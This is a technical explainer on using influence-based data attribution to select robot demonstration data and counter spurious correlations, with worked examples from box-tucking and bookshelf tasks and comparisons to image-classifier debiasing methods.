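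Chen and colleagues warn that their method may not work if the initial policy never succeeds, or if its runs don't represent all the strategies in the data. Their own hardest task, filling a cup with jellybeans, began with a success rate of 0%, so they split it into five subtasks and trained the classifier on the fraction completed. The base policy retrieved the cup in 70% of runs and placed it in 50%, so the runs differed enough to learn from, and full success rose to 20%.

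### Using the same data for a larger policy

Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned $\pi_0$, the large vision-language-action model, on the TuckBox data selected using the diffusion policy's scores. They gave it the instruction "Move the blue box underneath the white shelf", which favours neither strategy, and kept all the training settings the same. The model succeeded much more often when fine-tuned on the curated data than on the uncurated data.

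Their explanation is that sliding is unreliable under the shift whichever policy does it, so demonstrations of it will harm any policy that copies them faithfully. If this holds more widely, an engineer could save compute by calculating the scores with a small policy and using the chosen data to train a large one. But the transfer was imperfect, since $\pi_0$ did better than the diffusion policy on the uncurated data and only about as well or slightly worse on the curated data. Agia and colleagues caution that the same demonstration can influence different models differently.

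The test also shows that the brittle demonstrations still influenced $\pi_0$ despite its broad pretraining. This isn't surprising, because general knowledge about boxes would not reveal where the weight is.

Xu and colleagues found a similar transfer between two large models in simulation. They ranked demonstrations using $\pi_0$, removed the lowest 10%, and trained its successor, $\pi_{0.5}$, on the rest. Average success over 50 tasks rose from 57.0% to 67.3% in ordinary scenes and from 25.7% to 37.8% in randomised ones. They compared this with training on the full dataset, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from removing a random 10% instead.

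### What failures alone can show

With the displaced weight, lifting the box might work or might always fail. A policy that only slides the box produces the same runs in either case, so no calculation based on those runs and the demonstrations, including influence functions, can distinguish the two cases. Yet the engineer should keep the lifting demonstrations if lifting works, whereas keeping them makes no difference if it always fails.

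The formula for performance influence reflects this. A policy's probabilities over all possible rollouts must add up to one, so making some rollouts more likely makes others less likely. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)\big]=\int\nabla_\theta\,p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)\,d\tau=\nabla_\theta\,1=0.$$

If every rollout that the policy can produce has the same return $c$, the gradient of the expected return is $c$ times this average:

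$$\nabla_\theta J=c\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)\big]=0.$$

Performance influence is a product that includes $\nabla_\theta J$, which is zero here, so performance influence is zero for every demonstration. This follows from the formulas that Agia and colleagues published, and it holds for any value of $c$, including $-1$.

The one-decision example shows the same thing without any gradients. For a policy that matches the demonstrators' mix exactly, giving a demonstration extra weight shifts the policy towards that demonstration's strategy and away from the average. The score is then simply

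$$\Psi(\xi)=R(\text{strategy of }\xi)-J.$$

With a 2:1 mix, $J$ is $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ when lifting works. A slide scores $-1+\tfrac{1}{3}=-\tfrac{2}{3}$ and a lift scores $1+\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{4}{3}$, as before. If lifting fails too, $J$ is $-1$ and both scores are $-1+1=0$.

An engineer has only a finite number of runs, so the estimated scores may be non-zero by chance. If the training set contains 114 slides and 6 lifts, the policy slides 95% of the time, and the probability that 25 runs are all slides is about 28%. The table compares the scores estimated from such runs with the exact ones.

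| | Slide | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 25 failed slides | −0.05 | +1 |
| Exact score if lifting works | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Exact score if lifting also fails | 0 | 0 |

The estimate favours lifting in both cases because each failed slide counts against sliding, and so in favour of everything else. If lifting also fails, a larger sample would include a few failed lifts that cancel out this effect, but none has appeared yet.

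Changing the return the engineer assigns to failure shows how little the returns contribute here. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best or what the exact scores are, but when every run fails, it can completely change the estimated scores. With failures coded as $-1$, the lifts rank above the slides in the table. With failures coded as $0$, every estimated score is zero. With failures coded as $+1$ and successes as $+3$, the gap between them is still 2, but the slides rank above the lifts.

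Coding failures as $0$, which Agia and colleagues mention as an option, would therefore have erased the TuckBox ranking. Subtracting the average return would have erased it too. This is the most common of the noise-reducing methods that they suggest borrowing from reinforcement learning, a suggestion Agia repeats in his dissertation.

The surrogate is a more likely source of the ranking than chance. The argument that the average gradient is zero applies to the log-probability of an action. It doesn't apply to the squared size of the network's output, which Agia and colleagues used in its place. The average gradient of that quantity can stay well away from zero however many runs the engineer collects. Let $\bar v$ be this gradient, summed over the steps of each failed run and then averaged over the runs. With a return of $-1$ for each, the score of a demonstration becomes

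$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=-\frac{1}{H}\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\bar v^{\top}H_{\text{square}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{square}}(s,a).$$

Apart from the minus sign, this measures how closely the demonstration's gradients resemble those of the failed runs, so the method in effect ranked demonstrations by how unlike the failures they were. Demonstrations of sliding resemble failed slides most closely, so they get the lowest scores. This ranking is a sensible rule of thumb when a robot keeps failing in the same way, but it doesn't estimate how much each demonstration would raise the success rate.

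Agia and colleagues describe the method as linking failures to the demonstrations that influenced them, and here the scores did identify the demonstrations behind the failed behaviour. But to conclude that removing those demonstrations will help, we must also assume that whatever the policy does instead will work better. This was true in TuckBox, and the researchers knew it when they designed the task.

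A useful baseline would rank demonstrations by how much their images and movements differ from those of the failed runs, because it would use the same evidence as the gradient-based method. If it did equally well, gradients would have added little in this experiment. Gradients could still have an advantage, since slides and lifts begin with the same view of the box and may look alike for much of the approach.

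The base policy also violates an assumption behind the exact formula. An ideal clone of a 2:1 mix would slide 25 times in a row only about once in 25,000 attempts, so this policy had evidently collapsed onto the more common strategy. Removing 70 slides from its training set changed its behaviour completely, but removing one would probably have changed nothing, and a derivative at the base policy describes only the effect of a removal that small.

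### A third strategy that also fails

With only two strategies in the data, moving away from one means moving towards the other. Suppose the data also included 20 demonstrations in which the robot tips the box over and pushes it in on its side, that tipping also fails with the displaced weight, and that the base policy still slides the box every time. The similarities below are invented and assume that tipping looks even less like sliding than lifting does.

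| Strategy | Demonstrations | Similarity to failed slides | Score | Success with displaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | 80 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0% |
| Lifting | 40 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 100% |
| Tipping | 20 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0% |

The demonstrations of tipping the box, the strategy that fails, rank first. If the engineer keeps only the top 20 demonstrations, the new policy always tips the box and fails. The top 40 are half tips and half lifts, so a policy that imitates them perfectly succeeds 50% of the time. With the top 60, it succeeds 67% of the time, although a policy that settles on the more common strategy might do better.

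Exact log-probabilities would not solve this, because each failed slide would count equally in favour of lifting and tipping. Only runs that include tipping can show that tipping fails. A clumsy demonstration might rank well because an odd detour or a fumbled grasp also makes it look different from a failed slide.

The engineer would find the problem when the retrained policy failed its tests. Those failures would count against tipping, so scoring the original set again, using the failed runs of both policies, could remove it as well. Failures can therefore lead to a working strategy by elimination, but each round takes another training run and another set of tests. If only one of ten strategies works, this could take nine rounds. If none of them works, the robot needs new demonstrations.

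In TuckBox, the evidence that lifting works came from the 25 tests after retraining. The scores only suggested which policy to train next.

### Getting evidence about the untried strategy

Checking whether the alternative works before retraining usually saves effort. The simplest way is to run the base policy more times. If it succeeds by lifting 5% of the time, 59 runs give a 95% chance of at least one such success. This is feasible in simulation but tedious on a real arm, and it won't help if the policy never lifts.

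A single success can change the scores a great deal. With 24 failures and one success, the average return is $-0.92$. After the engineer subtracts this average, each failure counts as $-0.08$ and the success as $+1.92$, so the success has as much total weight as all the failures combined. The engineer should watch the video of the success before relying on it. If it was a lift, the lifts will rise in the ranking for the right reason, but if it was a lucky slide, the scores will mainly reflect whatever made that slide different.

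For this reason, making the shift milder is only a partial remedy. With a smaller weight, some slides would succeed, so the returns would no longer all be equal. The scores could then separate good slides from bad ones, but they would still contain no evidence about lifting. Giving partial credit for how far the box moved before it jammed has the same limitation, because it would only help rank the slides against each other. In the jellybean task, Chen and colleagues could use partial success because the base policy had completed some of the steps they wanted to improve.

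A better approach is to make the robot try the other strategy. There are several ways to do this:

- **Prompt for it.** A policy that takes written instructions could receive "pick up the box and set it down in front of the shelf". This is likely to work only if the instructions in the training data distinguish the strategies. $\pi_0$ had a single neutral instruction for all the TuckBox demonstrations, so it had no reason to associate either strategy with particular words.
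- **Start partway through.** The engineer can place the gripper around the box, as in the middle of a lifting demonstration, and let the policy continue from there.
- **Use an earlier checkpoint.** Chen and colleagues observe that a policy's behaviour is typically more varied early in training. A checkpoint saved before the policy settled on sliding might still lift occasionally, though it may also do so badly.
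- **Ask a person.** Someone can operate the arm by hand and lift the box a few times with the weight displaced. This tests the strategy without depending on the policy at all.

Five lifts with the weight displaced would have been enough to distinguish the two versions of the box task. If all five had succeeded, the true success rate of lifting would probably have been above 55%, compared with at most about 11% for the base policy. If all five had failed, retraining on the lifts would almost certainly have wasted a training run.

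The engineer should not simply average runs that use a prompted or hand-operated lift with the 25 failures, because the formula assumes that every run comes from the base policy acting freely. It is safer to use these runs as a separate test of whether the strategy works. The engineer can also score the training data using the successful lifts as a small set of held-out demonstrations under the shift.

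If the base policy's behaviour has collapsed to a single strategy, the engineer can retrain on a balanced set, for instance 40 slides and 40 lifts. This takes one extra training run, and the new policy may use both strategies. Its runs under the shift would then include both successes and failures, so performance influence would measure what it is defined to measure. But balancing requires strategy labels, and an engineer who has them could instead train on each strategy separately and compare the results.

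### Two working strategies that interfere

A dataset with two strategies can cause problems even when both work and conditions haven't changed since training. Xu and colleagues give an example from Stack Bowls, a task in which a two-armed robot stacks bowls onto the middle one. The right arm moves first in about two thirds of the demonstrations, and the left arm does in the rest. The trained policy sometimes mixed the two orders, so both arms moved towards different bowls at once, hesitated and occasionally got stuck.

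With curated demonstrations, the success rate on this task rose from 56% (14 of 25 trials) to 68% (17 of 25). The 95% intervals are 35% to 76% and 46% to 85%, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size. An improvement is plausible, but the evidence is far weaker than in TuckBox.

A simple model shows what scores to expect in such a task. Suppose each arm independently follows the right-first plan with probability $q$, and the robot succeeds only if both arms follow the same plan. The success rate is then $q^2+(1-q)^2$. At $q=\tfrac{2}{3}$ this is 56%, which matches the measured rate, though probably by coincidence, since real failures also have other causes. In this model, the exact performance influence is $+0.44$ for a right-first demonstration and $-0.89$ for a left-first one.

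The scores therefore favour the majority strategy, because more of the robot's behaviour already matches it. In TuckBox they favoured the minority strategy, probably because it was unlike the failed slides. The Stack Bowls runs include successes as well as failures, which is a sounder basis for the scores than 25 failed slides. But if the demonstrations were split evenly, every score would be zero, even though removing either half would raise success in this model from 50% to 100%. The scores are derivatives, so they measure the effect of small changes, and at an even split a small change in either direction makes almost no difference.

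Removing one of two good strategies also has a drawback. If something later blocked the right arm's usual first move, the robot would need the left-first demonstrations. An engineer who removes them to stop the arms from interfering with each other should keep a copy, and should test the new policy under the shifts likely in deployment before assuming that the simpler dataset makes it more robust.

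## When the shift exposes a misleading cue in the data

The box-tucking robot could not see that the weight had moved. A policy can also fail when the camera shows everything it needs, because it learned to choose its strategy using the wrong feature. Researchers call this a *spurious correlation*. The feature predicts the right action in most of the training data but doesn't affect whether the action works. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds and rare words in a text among the features models have learned this way. Such a policy works as long as the feature and the right action occur together, and fails when a shift separates them.

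### A background that predicts the wrong pull

Agia and colleagues built a case of this kind, called Bookshelf, in which a robot arm has to take a target book off a shelf. If the book is alone, the arm can simply pull it out horizontally. If another book is stacked on top, the arm has to pull vertically, or the upper book falls. The 120 demonstrations cover three of the four possible combinations:

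| | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book stacked on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White background | 60 | 20 |
| Dark background | 0 | 40 |

The two strategies are equally common overall, but on a white background horizontal pulls outnumber vertical ones by three to one. The stacked book predicts the right pull in all 120 demonstrations, while the rule "horizontal on white, vertical on dark" is right in only 100, so a policy could fit the data better by using the stacked book. A network may still learn to use the background, probably because it fills much of the image and is easy to detect.

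Neither strategy is brittle here, since each is right for its own situation. In the box task, an engineer could simply remove the slides. For the bookshelf, the engineer has to change how often each strategy appears with each background. Suppose a policy looks only at the background and matches the demonstrators' mix:

| Demonstrations removed | Horizontal : vertical on white | How often the policy pulls horizontally on white |
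|---|---|---|
| None | 60 : 20 | 75% |
| All 40 on dark | 60 : 20 | 75% |
| 40 horizontal on white | 20 : 20 | 50% |
| All 60 horizontal | 0 : 20 | 0% |
| All 60 with a stacked book | 60 : 0 | 100% |

Removing every horizontal pull would prevent the error, but it would also leave the policy with no example of a book standing alone. Removing the dark scenes would eliminate the correlation by leaving only one background, but the three-to-one imbalance on white would remain. Removing 40 of the horizontal pulls is better than it looks in the table. It leaves equal numbers of each pull on white, so the background no longer helps to predict the pull there. Training can then reduce the loss on those scenes only if the network uses something else, such as the stacked book.

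### Results on the bookshelf

Agia and colleagues kept the background white in every test and slightly varied the number and position of the other books. The base policy often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top. They used 25 runs to score the demonstrations, removed half of the training data and tested each retrained policy in another 25 runs. They count a third of the original data as spuriously correlated, presumably the 40 extra horizontal pulls on a white background.

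| Way of choosing the data | Success | Spuriously correlated share of the data kept |
|---|---|---|
| No removal (base policy) | 44% | 33% |
| Random | 48% | about 33% |
| Demo-SCORE | 44% | 67% |
| DemInf | 36% | 61% |
| CUPID-QUALITY | 20% | 30% |
| Performance influence | 84% | 14% |
| Oracle | 96% | 0% |

The oracle used the known combinations of background and pull to choose a more balanced set. It succeeded in 24 of 25 runs (96%), compared with 21 for performance influence, and chance could easily produce that gap. Performance influence improved on the base policy's 11 successes by 10, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Removing data at random barely helped, so the improvement did not come from having less data.

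DemInf and CUPID-QUALITY favoured the horizontal pull because it varies less, much as they had undervalued the lifts in the box task. But the share of spuriously correlated data doesn't fully explain the results. CUPID-QUALITY kept almost the same share as the original dataset, yet its policy succeeded in only 5 of 25 runs. That may partly be bad luck, or the method may have removed too many of the vertical pulls on white, which the shares in the table don't show.

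Unlike in the box task, the base policy sometimes succeeded, so the scores could draw on successes as well as failures.

### Why a classifier blames the stacked book

Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to separate the states of successful runs from those of failed ones, did not change the success rate. Agia and colleagues explain why with a simple case in which the robot succeeds when the target book is alone and fails when another book is on top. The background is white in every run, so the classifier can't use it to tell successes from failures. It learns instead to associate a stacked book with failure, because the stacked book separates the runs perfectly.

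Demo-SCORE then applies this classifier to the demonstrations. Every demonstration with a stacked book looks like a failure to the classifier, including the 20 that show exactly what the robot should do on a white background. Discarding them leaves proportionally more horizontal pulls on white, which makes the spurious correlation worse. The 67% in the table is the expected share if Demo-SCORE discards every demonstration with a stacked book.

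Attribution uses the same runs, but each failure counts against the demonstrations that made the robot's action more likely. Here, that action is a horizontal pull in front of a white background.

The background-only policy shows what scores to expect. Let $q=\tfrac{3}{4}$ be its probability of pulling horizontally on white, and suppose all the test runs have a stacked book, so that horizontal pulls return $-1$ and vertical pulls $+1$. The expected return is $1-2q$, with slope $-2$. The penalties of the two kinds of white demonstration have slopes $-1/q=-1.33$ and $1/(1-q)=4$. Two thirds of the demonstrations have a white background, so the second derivative of the average loss is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{q(1-q)}=3.56$. The scores are

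$$\Psi(\text{horizontal, white})=-\frac{(-2)(-1.33)}{3.56}=-0.75,\qquad \Psi(\text{vertical, white})=-\frac{(-2)(4)}{3.56}=+2.25.$$

Vertical pulls on dark backgrounds score zero because they affect only how this policy behaves on those backgrounds, which the tests never include. The same movement scores high on the other background, a difference that a ranking of strategies alone could not show.

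However, all 60 horizontal pulls score $-0.75$, so removing the 60 lowest-scoring demonstrations would eliminate the strategy. Agia and colleagues came close to doing this when they removed 54 demonstrations from a random nine tenths of the data, which contains about 54 horizontal pulls. Their real scores were less uniform, and some horizontal pulls apparently survived.

### The same pattern in Box Return

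Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in Box Return, in which a two-armed robot moves a box under a shelf. It can drag the box if the way is clear, but has to transfer it if there is an obstacle. The demonstrations fall into three subgroups in a ratio of about 3:2:1:

| Share of data | Tablecloth | Distractor objects | Obstacle | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dark | Yes | No | Drag |
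| 2 | Light | No | Yes | Transfer |
| 1 | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Transfer |

The trained policy tended to drag when it saw features of the first subgroup, and hit the obstacle. With 120 demonstrations, the subgroups have about 60, 40 and 20 members, the same numbers as in Bookshelf. The distractors correspond to Bookshelf's white background, and the obstacle corresponds to its stacked book. In the simple model, the smallest subgroup would again get the highest score because it shows the right strategy alongside the misleading cue.

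When Xu and colleagues curated the data, the smallest subgroup did gain weight, and success rose from 52% to 74%. A 74% success rate isn't possible with 25 runs, the number in their main robot tests, but 50 runs would give 26 and 37 successes. Even with 50 runs, the evidence is weaker than for Bookshelf, because they compare the result only with training on all the data. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing demonstrations by their scores.

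### Worst-group accuracy in image classification

Image classifiers have the same weakness, which researchers have studied with far more data. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds, but most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds over water. Researchers divide the images into groups by label and cue, such as landbirds over water, and report the *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. As *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains, ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the large groups have more effect on the model than the small ones.

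Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, applied data attribution to this problem before it was used on robot demonstrations in the experiments above. Their method, D3M, needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training data. It uses TRAK to estimate how much each training example $i$ raises or lowers the classifier's log-odds of the correct label on each validation image. Averaging these estimates over the images in group $g$ gives $\tau(g)_i$. The method then combines the groups:

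$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the classifier's loss on group $g$ and $\beta=1$. Groups with a high loss get more weight. With $\beta=0$, every group would count equally, and with a very large $\beta$, only the worst one would count.

For example, suppose one group has a loss of 0.2 and another a loss of 1.2, which gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A training example that raises the log-odds by 0.02 in the first group and lowers them by 0.01 in the second has a positive plain average but a combined score of about $-0.002$. D3M removes every example with a negative score and trains a new classifier on the rest.

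Jain and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, two tasks with photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, and MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The misleading cue is gender in the face tasks and the presence of negation words in MultiNLI. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary training | Auto-D3M, no group labels | D3M, validation labels | Best of three methods with all labels |
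|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

D3M did about as well as methods that know the group of every training example. The preprint *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) reports that D3M discarded about 10,000 of the age task's 50,000 images, while simple balancing would discard 30,000. Discarding every example with a negative score removed slightly more than the best number, so a negative score was a useful guide here, though it may not be in general.

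Auto-D3M doesn't need the validation labels. It groups validation examples by which training examples they depend on, finding the direction in which the validation examples' attribution scores vary most and treating those at one end as a separate group. The results are nearly as good, although for MultiNLI the researchers chose the direction by inspecting the examples, so a person still helped to find the cue.

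More recent work suggests that attribution isn't always necessary for this. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) slightly alters the inputs to a fully trained classifier and records which predictions flip. The classifier applies one general rule to examples that fit the spurious correlation but relies on details of individual images for the exceptions, so its predictions for the exceptions flip much more often. Rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. Auto-D3M reached a similar 81.0%, but Jain and colleagues trained 100 models to compute their scores, while Kumar's signal needs only two passes through the network per training example.

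*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise tries to choose a subset that represents all groups equally without knowing the groups. In the box task, the engineer needs evidence about which strategy works under the shift, and neither method would provide it. Data selection can also make a bias worse, as Demo-SCORE did on the bookshelf. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine this risk for image datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*.

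### How far the scores are causal

Agia and colleagues write that their method identifies demonstrations that "causally drive failure". That reasonably describes what the scores try to estimate, and retraining directly tests the effect of removing those demonstrations as a group. The policy trained on the chosen half succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 48% for the policy trained on a random half. This is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations caused the improvement.

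It is much weaker evidence about which visual feature the base policy used, or which one the new policy uses. The horizontal demonstrations share a white background, a book standing alone and a type of movement, so removing some of them changes all three at once. The retrained policy may now look at the stacked book, or it may simply pull vertically most of the time. Both explanations predict success whenever a book is stacked on top. Tests with all four combinations would distinguish them:

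| What the policy does | White, stacked | White, alone | Dark, stacked | Dark, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the stacked book | Vertical | Horizontal | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Uses the background | Horizontal | Horizontal | Vertical | Vertical |
| Always pulls vertically | Vertical | Vertical | Vertical | Vertical |

The engineer could also recolour the background in a saved camera image and check whether the policy's action changes. This directly tests whether the policy responds to background colour, without retraining the policy or running a robot, although an unrealistic edit could change the action for other reasons.

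The scores do offer a hint if the engineer compares the groups. A policy that ignored both the background and the stacked book would pull horizontally half the time, and its scores would be different from those of the background-only policy:

| Demonstration | Score if the policy uses only the background | Score if it ignores both features |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, white | −0.75 | −1 |
| Vertical, white | +2.25 | +1 |
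| Vertical, dark | 0 | +1 |

A large gap between the two kinds of vertical pull would suggest that the background is the misleading cue. But the engineer would first have to think of comparing backgrounds, and the gap could also come from any other difference between the white and dark scenes.

A harmful score can also come from a labelling error. When Jain and colleagues looked at the subgroups of face photographs with the most negative scores in the age task, such as young people with grey hair, they found that many of the examples were mislabelled. For instance, platinum blond hair was labelled as grey. Removing the five worst subgroups entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, while removing individual examples by their scores raised it to 75.6%. The subgroup descriptions captured only part of what made the examples harmful.

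Other tools look for the cue inside the model. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a classifier's internal representation into concepts and uses gradients to identify the biased ones, without labels for the bias. Correcting for these concepts while the classifier runs, with no retraining, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%. Methods that retrain with group labels reach 86.7% to 92.9%, though on a larger network, so this approach seems more useful for diagnosing the bias than for fully repairing it.

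An engineer who knows the cue also knows what to record next. The bookshelf data contain no book standing alone on a dark background, and filtering cannot add one. If the robot will encounter that combination, new demonstrations need to include it.

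## How accurate and stable the scores are

For both the box and the bookshelf, Agia and colleagues computed the scores from 25 runs of a single trained policy. Other runs, another random seed or other test conditions would have given somewhat different scores. The predictions also become less accurate as an engineer removes more demonstrations at once. An engineer can look for signs of most of these errors.

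### Too few rollouts

Performance influence is an average over rollouts, so it is noisy when there are few rollouts. Agia and colleagues varied the number of rollouts on three simulated tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from people of mixed skill. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift, in which an arm picks up a cube, and on Square, the nut task. On Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer, it took 50 to 100. The ranking counted as settled when the selected demonstrations showed similar trends in quality, as labeled in the dataset. This is a fairly loose standard, because two selections can have the same average quality but few demonstrations in common.

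Estimators of this kind are known to be noisy in reinforcement learning, but Agia and colleagues point out that ranking demonstrations correctly takes fewer runs than scoring them precisely. In the box example with the displaced weight, a single run is enough to get the ranking right. A failed slide adds −0.5 to the score of every sliding demonstration and +1 to that of every lifting one, while a successful lift adds −1 and +2. Lifting demonstrations rank higher in both cases, even though the estimated score of a sliding demonstration is −0.5 or −1 and the exact score is −0.67.

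Ranking is much harder with the ordinary box, where slides succeed 95% of the time and lifts 85%. The exact score of a slide is only +0.067, and an estimate from 25 runs has a standard error of 0.14, so it would rank the two strategies correctly only about two times in three. Reducing the standard error to half the score would take about 450 runs, or about 180 if the engineer first subtracted the average return from every return, which helps only when the outcomes are mixed. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how differently the strategies perform, and 25 is not a safe default for every task.

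A *split-half check* shows whether there are enough runs:

1. Divide the runs at random into two halves and score every demonstration from each half.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, and count how many demonstrations both halves would remove.
3. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

Comparing the rankings from two halves of the runs takes seconds if the engineer saved each demonstration's influence on each run. When removing 40 of 120 demonstrations, two unrelated rankings would agree on about 13 by chance, so an overlap of 15 is a warning sign, while 35 is reassuring. Because each ranking uses only half the runs, the comparison makes the full ranking look less stable than it is. A standard correction converts an average correlation of $r$ between halves to $2r/(1+r)$ for the full set, so 0.5 becomes 0.67.

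The check detects only the noise from the choice of runs. Both halves use the same policy, the same approximate Hessian and the same surrogate for the log-probability, so errors in these affect both halves alike. The 25 failed slides in TuckBox would probably pass the check easily, even though they contained no evidence about lifting.

### Removing many demonstrations at once

Each score estimates the effect of a small change, but curation often removes a large part of the data. In the 80/40 box example, adding up the scores underestimates the effect of removing slides, and the error grows with the number removed:

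| Slides removed | Predicted rise in $J$ | Actual rise in $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 20 | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| 40 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 60 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 80 | 0.444 | 1.333 |

After $k$ removals, the true rise is $120/(120-k)$ times the predicted one, because each removal gives the remaining demonstrations more weight and so makes the next removal matter more. Retraining and rescoring after every 20 removals would reduce the error. For 60 slides, the three predictions would add up to 0.521, compared with 0.333 from a single prediction.

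This error affects the predicted gain but not the choice of demonstrations, because the slides stay at the bottom of the ranking. Interactions between demonstrations are a bigger problem. Two near-identical recordings of a rare strategy may each seem dispensable because the other remains, but removing both eliminates the strategy from the data. Ranking demonstrations by their individual scores ignores such interactions, and Agia and colleagues expect this to limit the gains when the curated set is large.

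Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Let $f$ be a loss that should be low, and let $u_i=H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta)$ be the direction in which removing example $i$ moves the parameters. For a group $S$ with $u_S=\sum_{i\in S}u_i$, their estimate of the effect of removal is

$$f(\theta_{D\setminus S})-f(\theta_D)\approx\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,$$

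where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The first term is the ordinary sum of individual scores. Multiplying out the second gives a contribution $u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$ for every pair, which is usually positive when both examples change the loss in the same way. When an engineer adds data instead of removing it, the first term changes sign but the second does not, so the estimate penalises a candidate that resembles examples already chosen.

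For a simple classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. The bookshelf task may be a similar case in robotics. Two white scenes differ only in whether a book lies on top, and one has a vertical pull while the other has a horizontal one. The policy can learn from the two scenes together, but not from either alone, that the book is the relevant cue. Adding up the scenes' individual scores leaves out this benefit.

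The correction improved the match with actual retraining on all six combinations of dataset and model they tested, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. They also used it to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, adding one example at a time and updating the penalties. This gave the best results on five of seven tasks, in a setting where choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random.

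The correction would hardly help with the 60 slides, though. If the policy's one parameter is the probability of sliding, $J$ is linear in that parameter, so the second term is zero and the prediction stays at 0.333. If the parameter is the log-odds of sliding, the prediction rises only to 0.375. The correction accounts for curvature in the test quantity, but most of the error here comes from how far the parameters move.

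If the predicted gain falls further behind the measured gain as $k$ grows, that is a sign of group effects. An engineer can also check for these effects without a robot by retraining the policy on several random subsets of the demonstrations. The engineer uses the scores to predict how the log-probability of the actions saved from the test runs will change for each subset, then compares the predicted ranking of the subsets with the actual ranking. A diffusion policy again requires a substitute for the log-probability. The check takes several training runs, so it is practical mainly for small policies.

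### Randomness in training

Training the same network twice on the same demonstrations gives two different policies, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. In Cowling's ball-picking study, how often the arm started moving varied across four seeds more than twice as much as chance in the rollouts alone would explain.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then asks how the whole distribution changes when someone removes an example. Let $X$ be the measured output of a model trained on all the data, and $Y$ that of a model trained without the example. They compare three measures:

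- *Mean influence*, $\mathbb{E}(X)-\mathbb{E}(Y)$, is the change in the average output.
- *Variance influence*, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$, is the change in how much the output differs between training runs.
- *Wasserstein influence* is the distance between the two distributions, so it responds to changes in both average and shape.

These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, removing the training point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs. On images of handwritten digits, the measures identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance while barely changing the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

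In the box example, suppose an engineer removes 40 slides, leaving 40 slides and 40 lifts. If every trained policy mixes the two evenly, each succeeds in half its runs with the displaced weight. If each training run instead produces a policy that uses only one strategy, chosen at random, half the policies always succeed and half always fail. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, but in the second the result depends on which policy the engineer deploys.

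Scores from one checkpoint don't include this variation. They describe how one finished policy would change if the data changed slightly, but the demonstrations may mainly affect which strategy a training run ends up with. Mlodozeniec and colleagues approximate the new distribution without retraining by slightly shifting the parameters of each finished policy. This would probably also miss a jump from one strategy to the other.

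Randomness also makes leave-one-out retraining a poor test of individual scores. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, reliably detecting the 0.28-point gain from removing one slide demonstration would take about 10,000 policies trained with it and another 10,000 trained without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken. A low correlation between scores and the results of single retrainings therefore doesn't prove the scores are wrong.

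They also offer some reassurance about the formula by analyzing a method that needs more computation because it differentiates through every update of the training run. They prove that this method converges to the influence function as training goes on, apart from movement along directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The agreement was weaker earlier, which is a reason to be careful with scores from early checkpoints.

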